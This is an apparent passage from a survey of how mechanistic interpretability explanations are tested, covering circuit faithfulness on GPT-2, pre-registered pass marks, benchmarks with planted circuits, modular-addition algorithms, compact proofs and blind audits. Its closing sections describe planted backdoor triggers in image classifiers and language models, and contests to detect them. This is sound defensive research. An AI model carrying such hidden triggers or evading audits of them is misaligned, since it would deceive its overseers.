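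### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

If a circuit shows how a network produces its outputs, it should fail on the same inputs as the network. Teachers sometimes use wrong answers in a similar way to catch copying, because two students can easily reach the right answer separately but are less likely to make the same odd mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the IOI task. They counted GPT-2 small as wrong when it preferred the giver's name to the recipient's, which happened in 884 of 100,000 sentences. They then checked how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the model's correct answers and its errors. Besides Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, they tested circuits from ACDC, from EAP-IG (which estimates each connection's effect from gradients) and from Edge Pruning (which trains a switch for each connection). These are the percentages of matching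 answers:

| Circuit | Size | Correct answers, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Correct answers, resample ablation | Errors, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

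Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of GPT-2's errors. Most of the circuits reproduce far fewer, because they give the correct name where GPT-2 gives the wrong one.

An overall agreement score doesn't show whether an explanation reproduces GPT-2's errors. A rule that always named the recipient would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of sentences and reproduce none of its errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit, under mean ablation, agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8%.

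All three algorithms looked for circuits that match GPT-2's output probabilities, whether or not its answers were right. GPT-2's errors were rare in the examples used for the search, which might explain why the circuits missed them, but agreement was also lower on errors in a test where they were common. Gemma-2-2B got 38.4% of the examples wrong in a set of hard science questions used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors. Giving errors half of the weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

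Errors might also be hard to reproduce if GPT-2 scores the wrong name only slightly above the right one, since a small disturbance could then reverse the order. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers whose margins between the model's top two candidates were within 0.1 of the errors' margins. On IOI, they found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit still matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the paired errors, so small margins explain very little of the gap.

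They explain much more in some other settings. On the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's connections matched 80.0% of correct answers overall but 46.7% of the paired ones, which was lower than the 54.9% of errors it matched. Circuits don't always reproduce errors poorly. On the Python documentation task, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation.

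#### Putting the missing heads back

Zhang's team also tried to repair the IOI circuit by searching for additional heads, each active only at particular positions in the sentence, that made the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors. The search penalised circuits that lost more than 0.5 percentage points of agreement on correct answers. The team then tested the resulting 63 additions, without further changes, on 26,000 held-out sentences, including 225 on which the model made errors.

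Adding the heads raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit matched the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 points. That average alone would have given a researcher little reason to add the heads.

Two controls tested other reasons the added heads might help. The first made random additions with the same structure, in case any addition helps by bringing the circuit closer to the full model. These helped a little, but reproduced only 17.3% to 41.3% of errors, with a median of 29.3%. The second tested whether the extended circuit had become more likely to name the giver in general. It gave the giver's name a fixed bonus in the original circuit, large enough to lose as many correct answers as the extension did, and reproduced only 20.4% of errors. The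 added heads therefore carry information about which sentences GPT-2 gets wrong.

The team had chosen the heads under mean ablation, but the heads also raised error agreement under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on correct answers rose too. The size of the accompanying drop under mean ablation is less certain. On another 5,200 fresh sentences it was 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 the team had been willing to accept, so even a test on fresh sentences, the weakest kind of held-out test, can be worth repeating.

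Part of the missing mechanism involves the object in the sentence. In one example, the correct completion is that Courtney gave a bone to Sara, but GPT-2 predicts "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from the giver. When the team replaced this information with information from a sentence about a snack, the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the circuit does especially badly with certain objects, but the experiments don't show why a bone has this effect.

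Other additions are heads in the first layer that change how easily the name movers find the recipient's name. Restoring only this change reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 identifies the right name, not everything that interferes with it, so the original circuit may still be a good account of that skill. But it is a poor guide to when GPT-2 will fail, and predicting failures is often why people want an explanation. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing the model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for explaining its behaviour. They studied the repair in only one circuit and don't claim to have a general method for recovering missing computations.

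### When several circuits pass

A circuit can predict a model's behavior on a new kind of input even when many other circuits would predict it too. For example, in their copying experiments, Makou and colleagues derived each circuit from tokens in one frequency band and tested it on tokens from all the others.

The circuits differed a good deal, but frequency explained little of the difference. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band had 38.5% of their combined connections in common, and two from different bands had 36.6%. Of the connections that appeared for only one band, just 1% to 2% turned up in all three runs for that band. Adding these single-band connections to the core shared by all the circuits helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as it did on the band they came from.

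Accuracy depended on the direction of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, whereas circuits from common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger and including most of what the others used. In a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the circuits for rarer tokens weren't systematically larger, and the accuracy difference was reversed in four of the five models. The copying tests could also have missed a small specialisation, because they could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

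Circuits in Pythia-1.4B that share little more than a third of their connections can all do fairly well on unfamiliar inputs, so a good result supports each circuit without helping us choose between them.

Testing further from the training data doesn't necessarily help choose between explanations either. In 2026, researchers trained tiny networks on XOR and found several parts that each gave the right answer to all four possible inputs. They then compared the two best candidates with the full network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10. Neither was clearly better. When they trained the network without noise, the tests did separate some candidates, but one did better on noisy inputs and another did better far from the training data.

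When no choice of inputs separates the candidates, the researcher has to intervene inside the network, as in the two-pathway example.

### Fixing the pass mark in advance

A held-out test is much less useful if the researcher decides afterwards what counts as passing. Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, and the circuit then matches 85% of the model's answers. If the researcher chose the measure and a pass mark of 95% beforehand, the claim has failed. Otherwise, the researcher could reinterpret the claim to mean that the circuit "largely" reproduces the behaviour, or does so only on typical inputs. Either weaker claim may still be true, but it would need its own test.

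McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied this to a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights that tracks nested brackets. The explanation was a simplified version of the trained network in which McCann had labelled the role of each part. It had to pass four tests:

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence between outputs | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Largest average squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 |
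| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of patching parts | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured losses after ablation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The first test failed by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reports it as a near miss without changing the claim. Most of the divergence came from the network's estimate of how deeply the brackets were nested, because the network does not clearly separate neighbouring depths. McCann also tested a deliberately damaged version of the explanation that confused pairs of depths, and its divergence was nearly 1,000 times larger.

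Passing the three tests provides very little evidence for the explanation, as McCann makes clear. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path between two activations. For these tests, its predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, apart from rounding.

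McCann originally planned to estimate each effect from a single gradient. On three of five trained networks, that method's predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects. McCann kept the pass mark of 0.99 when changing the method, but failing the test could no longer count against the explanation.

The more informative test used four other networks with the same architecture and the same input and output weights, but different random initial values for the remaining weights. McCann aligned each network with the first as closely as possible, then used the first network's explanation to predict the effects of ablating parts of the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the pass mark, even though three of the four networks passed the test on outputs. These failures led McCann to look for a difference in internal coordinates. After rotating one network's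 activations to match another's, McCann could reuse a sparse autoencoder across networks, but the rotation did not make the failed predictions succeed.

A fixed pass mark stops a researcher from quietly lowering the standard, but the researcher could still choose an easier test. So the plan also has to specify the explanation, the inputs and interventions, and how the researcher will calculate the predictions. Publishing the dated plan before the experiment would let readers check whether any of these changed.

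## Do the checks pick out the right algorithm where it is known?

When researchers have chosen a network's algorithm themselves, they can check explanations against it and count how often false ones pass a test. They can't do this for GPT-2, because they have no known algorithm to check against. Human teams have also searched language models for behaviours that someone planted, but for the networks in this section the mechanism is known as well as the behaviour.

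### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language that handles every position in a sequence at once, as a transformer does. *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of such programs written with the help of language models, includes one that sorts a list:

1. For each number, select all the smaller numbers in the list.
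2. Count them. The count is the number's place in the sorted list.
3. At each position, select the number whose count matches that position.
4. Copy that number to the position.

For the list 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. These are the values' positions in the output, numbered from 0, so the program outputs 2, 5, 7. In the compiled network, attention heads select and copy, and MLPs compute functions of what is stored at a single position. A researcher can therefore compare a proposed circuit with the components that carry out the program.

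However, the right algorithm is known only down to the program's steps. Another program marks prime numbers by applying a Python function to each number. The compiler uses only the function's result for each possible number, so the network contains a table of primes but no method for finding them. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) also reports that the measurements needed to recover the effects of components in Tracr networks depend on how the researcher divides the activations into components.

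A bigger problem is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in the same few dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to. A circuit-finding method could do well on compiled networks largely by picking out the components that aren't zero. Compressing the activations makes these networks somewhat more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stay that way.

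### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used training to get around this. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the new network, then penalised three kinds of error during training:

- a wrong answer on an ordinary input;
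- a wrong answer after an interchange intervention on a component that has been assigned a step;
- any change in the answer after an interchange intervention on a component that has no step.

Earlier work had used only the first two penalties. To see why the third is needed, imagine a network that should compute $3x+2$ in one component. It has two spare components, and it adds up the outputs of all three. Training might produce

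$$n_1 = 3x+2, \qquad n_2 = x, \qquad n_3 = -x.$$

On the input 1, the network correctly outputs $5 + 1 - 1 = 5$. If we replace $n_1$ with its value for the input 4, the output is $14 + 1 - 1 = 14$, as intended. But replacing $n_2$ in the same way gives $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$, so $n_2$ can change the answer even though it is supposed to have no effect. Gupta and colleagues found influential components outside the circuit when they trained with only the first two penalties. When they used all three, the components inside the circuit were cleanly separated from those outside it.

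Whether a planted circuit is the right answer depends on the kind of ablation. The training swapped in activations from other inputs. When Gupta's team replaced components' activations with their averages instead, again only the components in the circuit mattered, but setting activations to zero also had effects outside it. The team accepts that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but notes that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Miller and colleagues had already found the same problem in a compiled network, where the correct circuit changed with the kind of ablation.

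The weights of the planted networks are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the weights of the compiled networks are. ACDC, the algorithm that prunes unimportant connections, also gave results on planted networks that were closer to its results on ordinary ones, as measured by accuracy after removing the parts it rejected.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it rates a connection in the true circuit as more important than one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On 16 of the networks, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison had found little difference between them, but it relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, such as the IOI circuit, and those may be wrong. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each connection's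 effect from a single gradient, did poorly. EAP-IG, a version that averages gradients along a path, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

Planting the algorithms in the networks may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they kept training until the networks passed every intervention test on the validation data. The small gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC, and these methods might not do worse on GPT-2. EAP-IG also relies on gradients, but the small gradients did not seem to harm it.

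### From planted circuits to ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit-finding methods on both kinds of network in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained a six-layer transformer to contain a simplified IOI circuit and scored methods on it as Gupta's team had. They also tested methods on four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using tasks that included IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The true circuits in these models are unknown, so the team measured faithfulness instead.

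They avoided choosing a single circuit size. Each method ranks the connections, and $C_k$ is the circuit made from the top share $k$ of them. Its faithfulness $f(C_k)$ is 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The circuit–model distance is the average gap over all sizes,

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

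which they approximated from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. Lower is better.

On the ordinary models, EAP-IG did best overall, in the version that averages gradients between two inputs. These are results for some of the ten methods on the IOI task:

| Method | Planted network, score (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
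| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Trained mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching changes each connection in turn and measures the effect directly, whereas EAP only estimates it. Patching was the most faithful method on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have suffered from using fewer examples, because it is so slow, and from testing connections one at a time when their effects combine. But both limitations also applied to GPT-2.

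Perhaps the planted network has some peculiarity that misleads this method. More worryingly, a ranking of connections might produce very faithful circuits and still be wrong about which connections the network uses. We can't use the benchmark to determine which of these happened, because we don't know which connections GPT-2 uses.

Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between performance on the planted network and on GPT-2 is about zero. Leaving out exact patching raises it to about 0.35. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because the benchmark tests circuits with resample ablation, which puts methods that used averages at a disadvantage on GPT-2. There was also only one planted network, and three sets of random scores averaged 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences between scores on that network probably mean little.

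Gupta and colleagues describe their collection as a worst-case test and say that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in a large one. The patching result makes that claim hard to sustain, because a method can apparently fail the planted test and still be very faithful on GPT-2. Passing the planted test doesn't guarantee success on a language model either, because each planted network performs a single task, whereas a language model performs thousands with overlapping parts.

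Later work has improved the faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that attracted eight new circuit-finding methods. Some combined the scores of several existing methods, and others discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The published results don't include the new methods' scores on the planted network, so we don't know whether the methods are better at finding true connections.

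The benchmark's other half tests methods for finding a variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. DAS, which trains a direction using the proposed algorithm, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. The choice of test pairs can easily produce a false positive. To compute 17 + 25, a person carries a 1. If a model does too, replacing its carry with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1, this kind of swap seemed to work in the middle layers when the pairs differed only in the carry. But in those pairs the answer's tens digit always changed with the carry. On random pairs the swap failed completely, and Mueller and colleagues think the activations probably held the tens digit.

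In the 2025 competition, non-linear maps considerably raised the scores for finding variables. Given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, these gains may come from the maps' own capacity.

### Clock or pizza

Researchers can also learn an algorithm by studying a tiny network very thoroughly. They seemed to have done this for modular addition, the clock arithmetic of the first section, in which a network outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved the task by adding angles, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks often use a different algorithm.

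In both accounts, the network places each number on a circle,

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where the whole number $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. In the clock account, the network multiplies the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ to add their angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer $c$. The score is

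$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Attention makes the multiplication possible, because a head multiplies the information at one token by a weight that depends on other tokens.

In the pizza account, the network takes the average of the two points:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

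All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the lines for different sums divide the circle like a pizza. The average gives only half the angle the network needs, and it can fall on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

Applying this to the two coordinates of the average gives roughly $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos w(a+b)$. The same calculation on coordinates rotated by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Comparing with each $c$ as before,

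$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

An MLP can easily compute absolute values, so this method doesn't need attention to multiply anything.

The extra factor depends on the difference between the inputs. On an ordinary clock face, $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, so $w$ is 30 degrees. Compare 4 + 4 with 2 + 6:

| Inputs | Difference | Clock score for 8 | Clock score for 9 | Pizza score for 8 | Pizza score for 9 |
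|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Both accounts give the right answer for both pairs, so accuracy can't distinguish them. They differ in how strongly the network should favour 8 for the second pair. A pizza network with only this circle also could not answer 1 + 7, because those numbers are opposite each other, so their average is the centre and every answer scores 0. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

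Zhong and colleagues tested this on two one-layer transformers with $p = 59$. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it was the same for every input. They took the score of the right answer for every pair of inputs and calculated

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread among pairs with the same difference}}{\text{spread among all pairs}},$$

where spread means standard deviation. If the difference between the inputs determines the score, as in the pizza account, $q$ is close to 0. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

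They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the inputs. The pizza method uses only the sum of the two points, so a nudge to $E_a$ has the same effect as an identical nudge to $E_b$. In the clock method the effects generally differ. The average similarity between the two effects was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the one with ordinary attention. Both measurements indicate that the first network uses the pizza method and the second doesn't.

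They also kept only one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared all its output scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The 75% is not good evidence for the clock, because the formulas share the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ and the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect pizza network.

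These measurements point to a family of methods more than to one exact circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ appears whenever a network adds the two circular embeddings symmetrically, whatever it does next. The circuits in their trained networks were more complicated than the derivation above. They also found networks between the two types, which may use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. When they varied how much of the attention was fixed, the preferred method switched quite sharply, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the clock. Many networks fit neither account. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

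*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm. In one group of neurons in Zhong's pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups with different spacings leave only one candidate. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly: a number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 can only be 8. The paper finds this pattern in a clock network too.

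The earlier result still holds, because the two types of network give different scores to 2 + 6. Anyone predicting when a network will have low confidence needs to know which type it is. The shared description may be more useful for comparing how networks learn arithmetic.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute followed over a harder task. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called $S_5$. The network receives two of these rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and has to name $ab$, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing $b$ and then $a$. Modular addition is also a group operation, and its group is made up of the rotations of a clock hand.

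Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element of the group so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network converts $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them and gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(abc^{-1})\big),$$

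where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With suitable matrices, the score is highest when $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing, which means that $c = ab$. For rotations of a clock hand, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock account is a special case. Chughtai's team supported the proposal with evidence from the output scores, the weights and ablations. They found the same family of circuits in many networks, although which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily.

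In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on the same kind of task and reached a different conclusion. They found that the hidden units were organised around cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. For example, the 24 rearrangements in $S_5$ that move the object in place 2 to place 3 form a coset. On this account, the network combines facts about which cosets $a$ and $b$ belong to, rather than multiplying matrices.

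A simplified case shows why this was hard to settle. Suppose $b$ moves the object in place 1 to place 2, and $a$ moves the object in place 2 to place 3. Then $ab$ moves the object from place 1 to place 3, and a network can give one point to every answer that also moves it there. If the network does this for all five places, each answer gets one point for every object that it and $ab$ send to the same place. The right answer gets 5 points and any other answer gets at most 3.

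Suppose instead that the network represents each rearrangement by a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3, column 2 if the object in place 2 moves to place 3. The trace in Chughtai's formula then also counts the objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, so the two methods give every answer the same score. Finding the representation in the weights doesn't separate the accounts either, because whether $a$ moves the object in place 2 to place 3 is both a fact about a coset and an entry in the matrix. Only evidence from the hidden layer, where the network combines $a$ with $b$, can separate them. Stander and colleagues looked there, so their results count against literal matrix multiplication more than against the role of representations.

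Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, re-examined one-hidden-layer networks and found structure that both accounts had missed. The networks are approximately equivariant in each input. Roughly, if we replace $a$ with $ga$ for some rearrangement $g$, the score for $c$ moves to $gc$ and its value barely changes. Their more complete description draws on both earlier explanations. They also changed the standard of evidence by asking whether each explanation was good enough to prove something about the network.

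### Proofs that are shorter than checking everything

We can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, without understanding how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed that a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible, because knowing how the network works lets us deal with many inputs together.

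Their networks read several numbers and output the largest. An invented example with four numbers between 0 and 63 shows how such a proof can go. There are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Suppose we have established two facts from the weights: the network's attention to a number $x$ is proportional to $e^x$, and its answer is right whenever the largest number gets more than 80% of the attention. If all the other numbers are at least $g$ below the largest, its share is at least

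$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{-g}}.$$

This is 71% for $g = 2$ and 87% for $g = 3$. The network must therefore be right on every list in which no number is exactly 1 or 2 below the largest. There are $62^4 + 2$ such lists, so the network's accuracy is at least 88%. We proved this bound without running the network on any list.

The true accuracy could still be 100%. On the list 10, 8, 0, 0, the number 10 gets 88% of the attention and the network answers correctly, but our proof excludes the list because it assumes that all three other numbers could be as close to 10 as the 8 is. We could include it by treating lists with only one number close to the largest separately, but this would make the proof longer. If our account of the attention were wrong, no valid proof could use it, and we might have to go back to checking every list.

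Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random seeds, with lists of four lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees can therefore be used together to score an explanation. This score accounts for rare failures, which an average over sampled inputs can miss.

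On $S_5$, the account by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues gave proofs that ran about three times faster than checking every pair of inputs, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. For the other 55%, the account may be wrong or the proof may be too loose. The team could not obtain any meaningful guarantee using only the explanations from the two earlier papers. Matrices and cosets may still be the right ideas, since a proof can also fail because a true explanation leaves out a necessary detail. Both earlier accounts had supporting experiments, but neither included enough detail about the hidden layer to explain why the network gets the answer right.

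The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Trained weights never match a simple description exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that would let us summarise them. When the network runs, they mostly cancel. Ten thousand errors of size $\epsilon$ with random signs typically add up to about $100\epsilon$, but a proof that uses only their size has to allow for $10{,}000\epsilon$. Each further layer can magnify this allowance until the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

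MLPs are a particular difficulty, because their units switch on and off in so many combinations. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, made progress on this in pizza networks. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ uses two directions in the circle, 90 degrees apart. With every direction $\varphi$ included, it becomes exact:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} |\cos(t-\varphi)|\cos 2\varphi\, d\varphi = \tfrac43\cos 2t.$$

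They found that the MLP approximates an integral of this kind, with each hidden unit contributing the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such sums, so a proof can cover the whole layer in time proportional to its number of weights, without checking every unit on every input.

A proof is evidence of understanding only if it takes less computation than an exhaustive check. The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used also produce proofs, but by automated search, and a researcher could run one without knowing what any part of the circuit computes.

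## Can investigators who do not know the answer find it?

Researchers who publish an explanation of a network have usually chosen the network, the behaviour and the tests, and they decide when to stop looking. Setting the pass marks in advance, as McCann did, removes some of that freedom, but researchers still know which result they hope for. Someone who already believes that a model has a particular hidden goal can browse thousands of features until one seems to match.

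A blind audit avoids this because a separate group plants something in the network, keeps it secret and grades the investigators' report against it. Researchers who run the audit as a contest call it an auditing game.

Casper (2023), in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, gave another reason to involve outsiders, complaining that researchers often picked models and tasks that suited their methods. He had therefore published two small networks in February 2023 and asked anyone interested to work out how they operated and what rule he had used to label their training data.

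### Casper's two networks

The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1. Entrants knew that the rule was simple, and they had one hint, a picture of a handwritten "1". Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), they report that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer detect images that resemble the hint, 31 detect images that resemble its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. The network answers 1 if either group of detectors is active enough, and otherwise 0.

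They measured the similarity between an image $x$ and the hint $c$ as $\sum_i x_i(c_i - \tfrac12)$, where $i$ runs over the pixels, and proposed that middling values get the label 0. Casper's rule was worded differently. It gave the label 0 to images at a middling distance from the hint, where the distance is $\sum_i |x_i - c_i|$. But if every pixel of the hint is either 0 or 1,

$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\big(c_i - \tfrac12\big),$$

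so each measure determines the other, and the two rules can disagree only because of grey pixels in the hint. The proposed rule matched the network's answers on 96.2% of images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used causal scrubbing, and 93% to 94% of the answers stayed the same when they swapped activations between images that their account treats as alike.

The causal evidence mattered because the right answer alone would have shown little about interpretability. Casper says the hint let one person find the labelling rule just by playing with the model, without looking inside it.

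The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Casper's rule was a deliberately irregular mixture of powers, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network made its decisions but did not recover the rule, which they argued the network had never learned. It seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs, and almost all of the computation happened in its embeddings. Casper accepted this as a solution but noted that it did not explain why the errors clustered along the curved boundaries between the classes.

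So an organiser can know what a network was supposed to learn and still be wrong about what it learned. An entrant who guessed Casper's exact rule would have matched the answer key but described the network incorrectly. Casper also took the result as a sign that neural networks tend to interpolate between examples instead of learning neat algorithms, but one tiny network trained on an irregular rule is weak evidence for that. Small contests of this kind continue, such as Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*.

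### Secret triggers in an image classifier

Casper's next contest used a larger image classifier and trojans, which are planted flaws that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Casper, Li and colleagues had planted 12 of them for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Four were triggered by a small patch pasted into the picture, four by a visual style such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object. For example, the network could classify a picture with a fork in it as "cicada". Nine interpretability methods produced images meant to reveal the triggers, and paid volunteers tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

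*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) invited outsiders to beat the existing record and to identify four secret triggers. The entrants already knew the 12 original triggers, so in the first part only the volunteers did not know them. Jieun Yun's team set a new record.

The second part was blind for the entrants too. They had the network and the class that each trigger produced, and they could use any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries contained 20 guesses in total, and 15 were right. All five named the spoon, and the entries from Yun's team and Angus Nicolson named all four.

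Both of these entries compared the network with a clean one. Nicolson measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of concepts and picked out those that mattered only to the compromised network. Yun's team looked for pairs of classes that only the compromised network confused. An auditor without a clean version for comparison would find this much harder. All four secret triggers were objects, so the perfect scores don't show whether these entries could find style triggers, which volunteers still had trouble recognising with any of the methods.

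### Which twin is compromised?

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams. One team trained two similar models, only one of which had a hidden flaw. The other team had to identify the flawed model and say what was wrong with it, sometimes with hints. They played six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models.

In the first round, the compromised classifiers labelled almost any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. On ordinary pictures, their accuracy differed from that of their twins by only 0.4 points on average. The investigators tried several ways of telling the twins apart:

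| Method | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Small pixel changes chosen to cause errors (FGSM) | 82% |
| The same, looking only at trucks after a hint | 100% |
| Integrated gradients, which trace an output back to pixels | 11 of 15 |
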